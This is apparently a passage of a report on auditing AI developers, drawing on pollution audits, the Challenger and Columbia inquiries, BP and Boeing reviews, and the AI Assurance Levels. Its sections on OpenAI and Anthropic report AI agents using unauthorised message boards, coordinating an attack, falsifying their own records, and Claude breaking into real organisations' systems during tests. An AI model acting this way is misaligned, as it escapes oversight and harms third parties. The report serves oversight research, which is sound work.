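Gujarat required industrial plants that could cause heavy pollution to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured the plant's emissions and sent the results to the state's environmental regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and could hire a different one next time. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues described what happened when the regulator changed this arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They followed 473 plants for two years and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system:

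- The regulator assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, which was well above the usual price.
- A separate team repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, usually at the same plant within days.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Even if every plant the auditors reported was over the limit, they missed nearly nine out of ten of the plants that were. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

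Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants where the new rules applied. The difference therefore came from the new system rather than from selecting more honest auditors. Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015.

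The trial tested all the changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. It also involved measurements that another person could repeat with the same equipment. Nobody can measure a committee's willingness to listen in this way, but a second team could retrace some of the decisions the auditor examined.

Suppose that an auditor traces 60 decisions at an AI developer and wrongly reports that five of them went through proper review. A second team re-traces 12 of the 60, chosen at random. The chance that it includes at least one of the five is

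1 − (48 × 47 × 46 × 45 × 44) / (60 × 59 × 58 × 57 × 56),

or about 69%. If the auditor had misreported only one decision, the chance would be 20%. A modest amount of re-checking is therefore a serious threat to an auditor who often bends the truth, and even a 20% risk may be enough to deter one who could lose a licence. This works only if the second team would recognise the error and has no reason to protect the auditor.

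### Accenture's position at Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, resembles Gujarat's old system in the most important respects. Anthropic chose the evaluator and pays it directly, and no established body existed to re-check the work. Brundage and colleagues propose creating such a body, which would be modelled on the American board that inspects financial auditors and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

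Accenture also has a commercial interest in Anthropic beyond its fee. In December, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming a joint business group to sell services built around Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture employees would be trained on Claude. According to Stanciuc, Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A damaging report about Anthropic from Faculty could therefore harm a product that Accenture sells to its clients and relies on itself.

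Faculty's expertise is a good reason to hire it. When Accenture announced in January 2026 that it would buy the company, Faculty had more than 400 AI specialists and already worked on safety with both OpenAI and Anthropic (eWeek, *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition*, 2026). Few nonprofits could supply so many people so quickly. However, Accenture planned to make Faculty's chief executive its own chief technology officer, which would give him responsibilities well beyond evaluation.

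Anthropic says it chose Accenture because the firm understands how businesses use AI in practice and will bring that knowledge to the evaluations. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic says it is paying the firm directly because the work is important and urgent, but would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term. Such funding would address the objection about the fee but not the one about the joint business. Accenture would not meet the first condition in the evaluators' open letter of 18 September even if a government paid Faculty.

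The business relationship may also be changing. In October 2026, etailment's *Anthropic-Beratung* (2026) relayed a report that Anthropic was joining the investor Hg in a new European consultancy, which would send AI specialists into companies and so compete with Accenture. Accenture's shares fell more than 4% that Friday. Accenture and Anthropic declined to comment. Accenture might become more willing to criticise Anthropic as the two become rivals, or it might become more careful because Anthropic could give more of its business to the new consultancy.

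No published finding by Faculty shows that any of this has affected its work, and Accenture has a large reputation to protect, which may make it more careful than a small pollution auditor in Gujarat. But Arthur Andersen, once one of the world's largest accounting firms, also had a reputation to protect. Koivula and Tlaie cite it as a warning because it earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

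Faculty's task may limit the damage from a conflict of interest, but it may also make its work less useful for judging Anthropic as an organisation. The announced work is to evaluate models, try to make them misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards, and other people can repeat many of these tests. Anthropic says that embedded evaluators can also follow decisions and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, but Faculty's announced work does not include those tasks. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic's partnerships with evaluators other than METR were still at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

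METR, which works without payment, publicly rejected the reasoning in one of Anthropic's risk reports. This one case can't show that METR did so because it was unpaid, since it also differs from paid reviewers in its staff and aims. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, The Straits Times reported. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

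Koivula and Tlaie propose a system closer to the one that worked in Gujarat. Developers would pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit, and the fund would select and pay the assessors. If each large company had contributed 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI in 2025, it would have paid between $10 million and $50 million. The fund would also rotate assessors who worked with only one company and give them a protected way to report interference.

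Deciding who controls a fund to pay auditors seems harder than raising the money. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. That is at least $200 million a year each, or four times the largest contribution that Koivula and Tlaie had in mind. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the first money, but the Forum belongs to the developers, who could agree among themselves to favour undemanding assessors. Brundage and colleagues call for standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and for waiting periods when people move between developers and auditors. Both measures would still be useful if a fund paid the auditors.

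Until such a fund exists, Anthropic could adopt part of the Gujarat design by letting METR repeat a random sample of Faculty's tests. For the sample to be fair, METR would have to draw it from a full list of the tests, including any whose results Faculty or Anthropic chose not to publish.

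## Commissions of inquiry and incident investigations

A commission of inquiry starts from a disaster and works backwards to the decisions that led to it, whereas consultants and embedded evaluators usually examine a company that appears to be working and have to guess where its problems are. Commissions usually have government backing, specialist staff, months to work and a duty to publish a report. Some can compel witnesses to testify, but political weight may be enough. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill never got subpoena power, because the Senate did not pass the necessary bill, yet it published a detailed account in under eight months.

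Investigators work backwards from a known outcome, which exposes them to hindsight bias. For *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about an obscure nineteenth-century war. Those who knew how it had ended judged that outcome more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew.

Even experts judge a decision more harshly when they know it turned out badly. In *Effect of Outcome on Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient had been injured. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. A commission that investigates deaths is therefore likely to judge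 the people involved more harshly than it would have before the deaths occurred. It also seldom studies the occasions when people made the same choice and nothing went wrong.

### The Rogers Commission on Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of the booster rockets had failed in the cold. President Reagan appointed the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, the former secretary of state William Rogers. In four months, it interviewed more than 160 people and collected about 6,300 documents totalling 122,000 pages.

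The Rogers Commission called the decision to launch Challenger flawed. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, had recommended in writing against launching below 53°F (12°C). Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged the recommendation during a teleconference, and Thiokol's managers then reversed it. The officials who gave final approval did not know about the original recommendation or that the engineers still objected.

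The commissioners who investigated the Challenger accident compared testimony with records and found that senior NASA officials had not known about a formal constraint on launches. NASA had imposed the constraint in July 1985 because of damage to the booster seals, and Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, had waived it for six flights in a row. NASA reviewed each flight at four levels, from the contractors up to a senior official in Washington, and officials at the top two levels had not known about the constraint or the waivers. Mulloy testified that everyone knew about the problem and that it was in the review records. The commissioners read the records of the readiness reviews for Challenger, several inches of paper, and found no mention of it.

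The commissioners also asked people on the same call what they had heard. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle projects office, thought Thiokol was recommending a delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions for the right people to look into, and decided not to inform the next level of management.

The commissioners sometimes learned most from what witnesses left out. After many hours of testimony, they were surprised to realise that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference. An auditor who checked only the organisation chart would have found a safety department and might have counted it in NASA's favour.

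### Feynman's question about risk

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, wrote *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. Feynman pointed out that if management was right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

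In his memoir *"What Do You Care What Other People Think?"* (1988), Feynman described testing this difference at Marshall. He asked three engineers and Lovingood to write down, without talking to each other, the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a flight to fail. The engineers' answers ranged from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 300. Lovingood wrote that nobody could quantify it, then gave a figure of 1 in 100,000 when Feynman pressed him. Writing the answers separately mattered because the engineers might have moved towards their manager's figure if he had spoken first.

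The shuttle's record before the Challenger accident could not have settled the disagreement between the engineers and the managers. If 1 flight in 100 failed, as the engineers estimated, the chance of 24 successful flights in a row was 0.99^24, or about 79%. If 1 in 100,000 failed, as the managers estimated, the chance was almost 100%. After one loss in 25 flights, the record was almost 800 times as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'.

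An auditor in 1985 could not have used the flight record to decide which group was right, but could have discovered that their estimates differed by a factor of a thousand and asked the managers how they had reached theirs. The same question would be useful at an AI developer that has not yet had a serious accident, because a short run of safe releases is equally poor evidence that the next one will be safe.

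### How Vaughan disputed the commission's account

The Rogers Commission put much of the blame on managers. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, it found that Marshall's and Thiokol's managers were aware of the hazard in the joints, or ought to have been, yet neither told senior officials about it nor moved quickly to reduce it. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the commission criticised Marshall and Mulloy especially harshly and described "unrelenting pressure" for more flights. Many people concluded that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule.

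Diane Vaughan began the research for *The Challenger Launch Decision* with much the same idea. She spent about a decade on it, using the documents and interview transcripts that the commission had left in the National Archives and interviews of her own. At first she took the waivers as evidence of misconduct, because in ordinary English to waive a rule is to set it aside. When she read NASA's procedures, she found that Mulloy had followed the rules by waiving the constraint. A waiver was a required step, in which engineers had to record the problem and explain why they thought it was safe to fly.

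Vaughan then read the earlier decisions in the order the participants had experienced them, and found a gradual process that she called the normalisation of deviance. Thiokol's engineers had taken part in it. Roger Boisjoly, one of the strongest opponents of the launch, testified that laboratory tests had given him a "comfort basis" for continuing to fly under normal conditions.

On the evening of the teleconference, the engineers' argument about the cold also looked weaker than it does now. The seals had leaked on the coldest earlier flight, at 53°F, but also on one at 75°F. Marshall's managers asked for better data, as they usually did when a contractor wanted to change an accepted position. Once Thiokol withdrew its objection, the managers did not think the rules required them to report the discussion to their superiors. In Vaughan's account, they helped cause the disaster by following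 rules under which the danger had become acceptable.

The commission's report partly supports Vaughan. It states that neither Thiokol's management nor Marshall's project managers appear to have believed the damage was critical, but elsewhere it describes how managers minimised the joint problems in their briefings and finally treated them as an acceptable risk. Vaughan's documents are strong evidence about the waivers, because anyone can compare them with the written procedure. Following the procedure does not make a decision sound, however. The documents are weaker evidence about what managers privately believed, since people under investigation have good reason to present themselves as following the rules. In *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009), Allan McDonald, the Thiokol engineer who refused to sign the launch recommendation, described pressure from NASA and a later attempt to hide it.

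The commission had much of the evidence that Vaughan later used, so a lack of access does not explain the difference. It had four months rather than Vaughan's ten years, it had to explain seven deaths to the public, and it knew which of thousands of technical problems was fatal. It also interpreted some of NASA's vocabulary as an outsider would. An auditor at an AI developer could misread a word such as "exception" or "override" in the same way, since it may mean a breach of the rules at one company and a routine approval at another.

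Such a misreading can lead to the wrong remedy. NASA could solve the problem by replacing its managers if their dishonesty had caused the accident. But if the organisation had gradually taught honest people to accept the damage, their replacements would learn to accept it too.

### Organisational research in the Columbia inquiry

NASA had replaced the managers by 1 February 2003, when the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth and killed another seven people. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and damaged the left wing. NASA appointed the Columbia Accident Investigation Board under a plan it had drawn up in advance, and rewrote the charter after critics questioned the board's independence. The 13 members, led by the retired admiral Harold Gehman, had a staff of more than 120 and the help of about 400 NASA engineers. In almost seven months, the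 board examined more than 30,000 documents and held more than 200 formal interviews.

The Rogers Commission questioned many of its most important witnesses in televised hearings. The Columbia board also held public hearings, but it promised confidentiality to the people it interviewed in private, so a junior engineer could describe a manager's behaviour without the manager reading the transcript. Confidentiality also prevented outsiders from checking much of this evidence.

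The board also investigated the organisation itself and concluded that NASA's culture had contributed to the accident as much as the foam had. Vaughan testified before the board and then helped write its report. The board drew on Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, according to which small failures in complicated, tightly linked systems can combine in ways nobody foresees. It also used research on organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, and compared NASA with the US Navy's programmes for submarine safety and nuclear reactors.

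These comparisons led the board to ask how NASA had come to regard the foam as a maintenance problem, as well as who had ignored it. Foam had hit the shuttle on many earlier flights, and each safe return made the next strike seem less alarming. During Columbia's last flight, engineers asked three times for pictures of the wing, but managers never obtained any. The engineers found that they had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, although a safety review would normally require others to prove it was safe.

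The resemblance to Challenger supports Vaughan's explanation over the simpler one about bad managers, since the same pattern appeared 17 years later among different people. But the board had invited Vaughan to help interpret the evidence, which made the board more likely to find what her theory predicted. Its strongest evidence is therefore the records of earlier foam strikes and of the requests for pictures, which existed before anyone applied a theory to them. Two accidents at one agency also cannot show how often organisations behave like this without having an accident.

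### The Baker panel and Deepwater Horizon

Two later panels came closer to an organisational audit because neither had to explain a particular accident. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured about 180, and the US Chemical Safety Board urged BP to set up the first panel. BP appointed and paid the panel, and James Baker, another former secretary of state, chaired it.

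The Baker panel examined safety management and culture at BP's five US refineries. Its members and staff visited the refineries, read company documents and interviewed more than 700 people, from hourly workers to senior executives. More than 7,000 people answered its survey, and technical consultants inspected equipment and procedures. The Chemical Safety Board investigated the explosion separately.

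In its January 2007 report, the panel distinguished personal safety (falls and similar injuries) from process safety (fires, explosions and toxic leaks). BP had cut its rate of personal injuries and wrongly took this as a sign that its refineries were under control. The panel also found that BP's leaders had not made process safety a priority, that some refineries tolerated serious departures from safe practice, and that staff at several of them did not trust management. The Cherry Point refinery in Washington State had a much better culture than Texas City, a difference that a company-wide average would have hidden.

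BP accepted the recommendations and appointed a member of the panel to monitor its progress for five years. In October 2009, however, the federal workplace safety agency proposed a record fine of $87.4 million, mostly because BP had not fixed hazards at Texas City that it had agreed to fix after the explosion.

On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded while working on a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven people died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. Managers from BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, were visiting that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work. The Baker panel had previously warned BP's refineries against relying on injury records of this kind.

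The panel's remit did not cover drilling, so it would be unfair to say that it missed the danger. BP's culture was also not the only cause of the disaster, since other companies, including Transocean, contributed to it. But the panel had found a weakness in how BP's leaders thought about risk, and those leaders were responsible for much more than five refineries. BP had good reason to check whether its drilling managers made the same mistake. An auditor who finds such a weakness in one division of an AI developer should at least say which other divisions report to the same executives and have not been audited.

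### The expert panel on Boeing

Congress ordered the second review in 2020, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees approve aircraft designs on its behalf, and Congress wanted experts to assess this arrangement and Boeing's safety culture. The panel's 24 members came from government agencies, airlines, manufacturers, unions and universities. One of them, the MIT lecturer Javier de Luis, had lost his sister in the second crash.

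Over about a year, the panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, used seven surveys, held more than 250 interviews and met employees at six company locations. In February 2024 it published 27 findings and 53 recommendations. It found a disconnect between senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture. Boeing's written procedures for managing safety reflected international and FAA frameworks, but many employees did not understand their own part in them. Employees also doubted that the company would keep their reports anonymous and protect them from retaliation.

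This is decoupling on a large scale. The panel detected it by comparing the procedures with what employees knew about them. An auditor who read only the 4,000 pages would have concluded that the company followed the accepted frameworks.

The expert panel did not have to investigate particular accidents. On 5 January 2024, shortly before the panel published its report, a door-sized section blew out of a 737 MAX 9 during an Alaska Airlines flight. Accident investigators later found that four bolts had been missing when the aircraft left Boeing's factory. The panel wrote that quality problems which became public during its work had amplified its concerns.

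Most of the panel's work took place before the blowout, so the case is some evidence that a review of safety culture can detect weaknesses before their effects are visible. But an airline could not have used the panel's findings to identify which aircraft lacked bolts. The FAA had already limited production of the 737 MAX, and after the report it gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan for improving quality. The FAA was responding to the blowout as well as to the panel, so it is impossible to tell how much effect the report had on its own.

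### Six days at OpenAI

No commission has yet investigated an AI developer. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research carried out the closest equivalent, an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes their work at OpenAI in unusual detail.

On 29 July 2026, the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, their instructions, the sequence of events, and whether the agents had cooperated or hidden their actions. OpenAI asked for the question on whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour, and set the period, from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits.

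| Visit | Evidence available | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts of agents' work, later about 285, and 1.2 million entries from a board where agents had left each other messages | The full set of entries arrived late on the last day, and the investigators did not know how complete the transcripts were |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts and entries | The transcripts covered only a minority of the agents' activity |
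| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | Many transcripts lacked small parts |

After the first visit, the investigators submitted a draft that said they could not draw confident conclusions. They also asked OpenAI for broader data, but offered to continue without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose this faster option, saying it would need substantial extra time to reconstruct everything they had asked for.

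To measure the gap, the investigators then drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of them to an agent in the transcripts they had. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then collected a much larger set of transcripts and invited the investigators back.

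On the third visit, Wijk and colleagues found the probable source of 99 out of 100 randomly chosen messages. If the new set of transcripts had covered only 95% of the messages, the chance of tracing at least 99 would have been about 4%. They concluded that their transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board, though missing passages reduced the share of activity they could read to a little over 90%. This test is probably the most useful thing an organisational auditor could borrow from the investigation, because it replaced a general worry that OpenAI might have left something out with a number that OpenAI could check and then improve.

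The extra evidence changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that some agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own records. They also discovered that a word used throughout the messages, which they had taken for a phase of a project, was an agent's name. They corrected this error only because they went back. Like Vaughan with the waivers, they had read the text correctly but misunderstood what it meant.

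Another problem was that the investigators relied on AI agents whose work they could check only in part. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is roughly a short word or part of one), and the agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as had about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Future investigators could reduce this risk by having a different developer's model repeat some of the analysis, if the company allowed it.

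### What the investigators could not ask

The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers, mostly about the agents' behaviour and how the company had put together the data. They describe the researchers as forthcoming. But the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation and its plans to prevent another attack. The investigators therefore learned much more about how the agents had organised themselves than about how OpenAI was organised.

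An organisational inquiry would have spent much of its time on the week before the attack. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal systems. The company started a security investigation the next day and paused some evaluations. On 7 July it approved a restart, and the experiments that led to the attack began. OpenAI has also said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

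The approval on 7 July is the closest parallel in this case to NASA's decision to launch. Whoever gave it had some knowledge of what had gone wrong three days earlier. A commission would want to know who that was, whether anyone had objected, and what the people investigating the outage had told them. The answers might reflect well on OpenAI, because it had replaced the affected system before the restart. Engineers at large companies deal with many outages that lead to nothing, so this one can look like a more obvious warning in hindsight than it was at the time. A fair inquiry would compare this restart with several others.

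METR has described a fuller investigation, which would trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR thinks this could take weeks or months. In Painter (2026), *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, METR's president told a subcommittee on 30 September that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done. The hearing brought the incident some of the political attention that a commission receives, but it did not have a commission's staff or months to investigate.

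Vaughan could challenge the Rogers Commission because its documents and transcripts were in a public archive, but nobody outside OpenAI can yet use the 1,300 transcripts to challenge this investigation. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can judge the investigators. She admits that her own team published a description of its methods but not its code or the instructions it gave its AI agents. A sealed archive that opened after a few years would protect OpenAI's current secrets and still let someone correct the report.

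### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar incidents of its own. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions.

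A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the test machines connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told Claude that they were not. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. They are therefore well suited to an organisational inquiry, which could establish who was responsible for checking the connection and why neither company noticed it until July.

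Anthropic later signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. These terms are considerably better on time and access than those for the Hugging Face investigation. They would let METR check whether the three incidents were part of a wider pattern, which the investigators at OpenAI could not do.

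METR does not appear to have published any findings from the investigation of the incidents by early November. According to The Indian Express, METR's 5 November study of how fast Anthropic's research is progressing is separate from that investigation. The investigation may still be under way, since at the end of August Anthropic had described it only as planned.

### What a routine audit could copy

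An auditor can use several of these methods even when there has been no accident. The auditor can ask engineers and managers to write down their estimates of a risk separately, as Feynman did, and can test whether a company's records are complete by tracing a random sample, as Wijk and colleagues did. The auditor can also promise interviewees confidentiality, if the contract allows it, and interview enough people about one decision to notice if none of them mentions the safety team.

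Anthropic's search of its old test runs suggests another method. When one developer reports an accident, auditors at other developers could ask them to search their own old runs for the same fault, then check a sample of the results. Auditors doing a routine audit would then have a specific fault to look for, which is normally a commission's main advantage. The developers would have to keep their old records, and the auditors would need access to runs that had seemed uneventful.

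A routine auditor can avoid some of the hindsight that affects a commission. The auditor could choose ten past decisions to release a model, some of which turned out badly. A colleague would remove everything written after each decision, and reviewers who do not know the outcomes would judge whether the decision was reasonable given the evidence available at the time. If they approve most of the decisions that turned out badly, the fault may lie in the company's rules rather than in the people who applied them. This would be difficult with famous incidents, because the reviewers would recognise them, but most decisions inside a company never become public.

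Other advantages depend on an accident having happened, so they are much harder to reproduce. NASA would not have spared 400 engineers to help outsiders study a shuttle programme that seemed to be going well. BP opened its refineries to the Baker panel after 15 deaths, and Congress ordered the review of Boeing after 346 deaths. Investigators can also use the accident to decide which of a hundred thousand pages to read first. A routine auditor who found the records of NASA's O-ring waivers in 1985 would also have found waivers for many other parts NASA depended on, and would have had no particular reason to examine the O-rings first.

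Investigating near-misses can provide some of these advantages earlier. Investigators have a definite event to work back from, and witnesses have less to fear because nobody has died. A contract or law could require an outside investigation whenever a developer pauses its evaluations for security reasons. Under such a rule, investigators could have started work at OpenAI on 5 July, two days before the company approved the restart.

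## Turning findings into a published judgement

After the visits and interviews, the auditor usually has mixed evidence that most readers will never see. The auditor has to decide what it shows, compare that with some standard of good practice, and tell readers how much they can rely on the judgement.

### When the evidence disagrees

The hypothetical developer described earlier requires its release committee to answer every objection in writing before it approves a model. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether objections ever change a release. The auditor reads two years of records, interviews engineers and attends four committee meetings.

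| Evidence | First impression | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Records | The committee answered all 14 objections in writing, and five of the 14 launches were late | Launches slip for many reasons |
| Interviews | Nine of 12 randomly chosen engineers say it is pointless to object | They may be repeating one another |
| Observation | Committee members question the test results closely and once ask for another week | They know the auditor is watching |

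The auditor should ask how likely each piece of evidence would be if objections made no difference, rather than count two pieces for the committee and one against. A committee that ignored objections could still answer them all in writing and behave well for four meetings, so neither the answers nor the behaviour is strong evidence that it listens. The interviews are also weaker evidence than they seem, because five of the nine engineers describe the same release, so the interviews cover at most five cases.

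The auditor therefore goes back to the five late launches. Two were late because servers arrived late, and the committee postponed the other three because of an objection. The auditor then sorts the 14 objections by date. Six came before the company had promised a customer a launch date, and eight came afterwards. All three postponements followed objections among the first six.

The committee may listen to objections only until someone has promised a customer a date. That would explain the disagreement, because the engineers test finished models and so usually object late, whereas the four meetings concerned models that nobody had yet promised to a customer.

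If timing made no difference, the chance that all three postponements would fall among the six early objections is

(6 × 5 × 4) / (14 × 13 × 12),

or about 5%. That is suggestive, but the auditor noticed the pattern only after looking at the data, and people who search through records for patterns usually find some. The auditor could fairly report that none of the eight late objections delayed a launch, and that a promised date probably explains this. Checking the next few releases would show whether the pattern continues.

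When METR assessed research at Anthropic, staff polls implied a far larger speedup than the benchmarks did. METR gave the polls little weight, partly because staff had put little effort into answering them, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An auditor's confidence in a result is separate from how favourable the result is. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor could in principle be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor. Auditors in other industries already distinguish between "limited" and "reasonable" assurance, where assurance means the degree of confidence an audit justifies in its conclusion. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) extend this distinction to four levels.

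| Level | Evidence about the organisation | What the auditor takes on trust | Length and estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Organisation chart, written statements, interviews with key staff about reporting lines | Most of what the company says | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Decision records, past incidents, figures on computing power, interviews in several departments | That the areas examined are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Several months; $1 million or more |
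| AAL-3, high | Any system, process or decision; interviews with all relevant staff; major decisions as they happen | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years; several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Full access for several independently chosen teams, surprise inspections, records that nobody can alter unnoticed | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | Continuous; several million dollars a year |

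An AAL-1 audit can reveal a glaring gap between a company's policy and its other documents, but not a gap between the documents and what people do, so it cannot detect decoupling. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and can find carelessness, favourable test results chosen by the company, and broken rules in the areas examined. A company that had hidden something for years could still avoid detection.

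AAL-3 would expose most concealment, but Brundage and colleagues think that someone who expected the company to cheat at every opportunity would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high. They designed AAL-4 for situations like this, such as checking whether the United States and China were keeping an agreement on AI safety.

The top two levels are not yet feasible, mainly because the auditor would have to show that the company has no important activity it hasn't disclosed. That requires a reliable account of what the company's chips were doing, backed by cryptographic evidence, which Brundage and colleagues consider technically difficult to produce. AAL-4 would add hardware checks, including taking some chips apart to look for tampering. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried a way of running tests inside protected hardware, but only on small systems that were not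 in commercial use.

Other obstacles are organisational. AAL-3 requires several accredited auditors whom the company does not pay, and an oversight body that can inspect the audit. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still asking others to create an accreditation scheme. They guessed that AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon.

Some of what AAL-3 requires needs no new technology. A developer could now let an auditor interview anyone and watch major decisions being made, much as Dutch bank supervisors sit in on board meetings. This would greatly improve an organisational audit even if the auditor could not rule out a secret training run.

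AAL-2 is the lowest level that could support a claim about how a company works. At AAL-1, any statement about the company's processes applies only to the system the auditor examined. At AAL-2, an auditor could say that the release committee followed its rules in the cases sampled, or that engineers in four departments waited nine days on average for a reply to a warning. A claim that the company as a whole listens to warnings would need something closer to AAL-3, because at AAL-2 the auditor may not have sampled the worst department.

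Neither METR nor Brundage and colleagues have published a rating of METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic, so its place on the scale is a matter of interpretation. The range of information it used seems close to AAL-2. Its dependence on the company looks more like AAL-1, since two Anthropic researchers collected much of the data and METR did not test the unreleased models itself. The assessment arguably falls between the two levels for research speed, but it cannot be rated for Anthropic's governance, which it did not examine.

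### Whether there is anything to audit against

The release committee in the invented example answered every objection in writing, so it broke no rule. An auditor who thinks it should also have listened to late objections needs a standard other than the rules to judge it by.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity in September 2026, argued that this is premature because developers' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. She thinks no company makes public claims that cover all the important questions, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control.

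Cotra wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk, looking for evidence however they can, and publishing as much of it as possible. Developers could then copy one another's safety practices. She says that researchers at AI companies already read competitors' risk reports for this purpose but seldom find enough detail, and that private exchanges between competitors have been very hard to arrange. Scientists outside the industry could also help write standards. A catastrophe would harm them like everyone else, but they have less to gain from rapid progress than a company's employees do.

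The two sides disagree about what to do first, but they are closer than they may sound. Cotra considers verification a valuable role for outsiders, and three of her METR colleagues co-wrote Brundage's paper, though its co-authors did not necessarily agree with all of it.

METR's own work gives some support to both. In its critical review of Anthropic's argument about automated research in May, METR (2026) also objected that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI would substantially speed up research before fully automating it. So an outsider can find faults in the case for even a broad claim. But METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, so checking Anthropic's argument alone would not have established how large the risk was.

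Cotra's objection is weaker for many organisational questions, because claims about a company's procedures can be much more precise than claims about its models. An auditor does not need a science of AI risk to check whether a safety officer has the power to stop a release, whether staff have an anonymous reporting channel, or whether the safety lead received the test results five days before a decision. The law already requires some of these things. A developer that has written a vague rule could make it precise without waiting for a scientific discovery.

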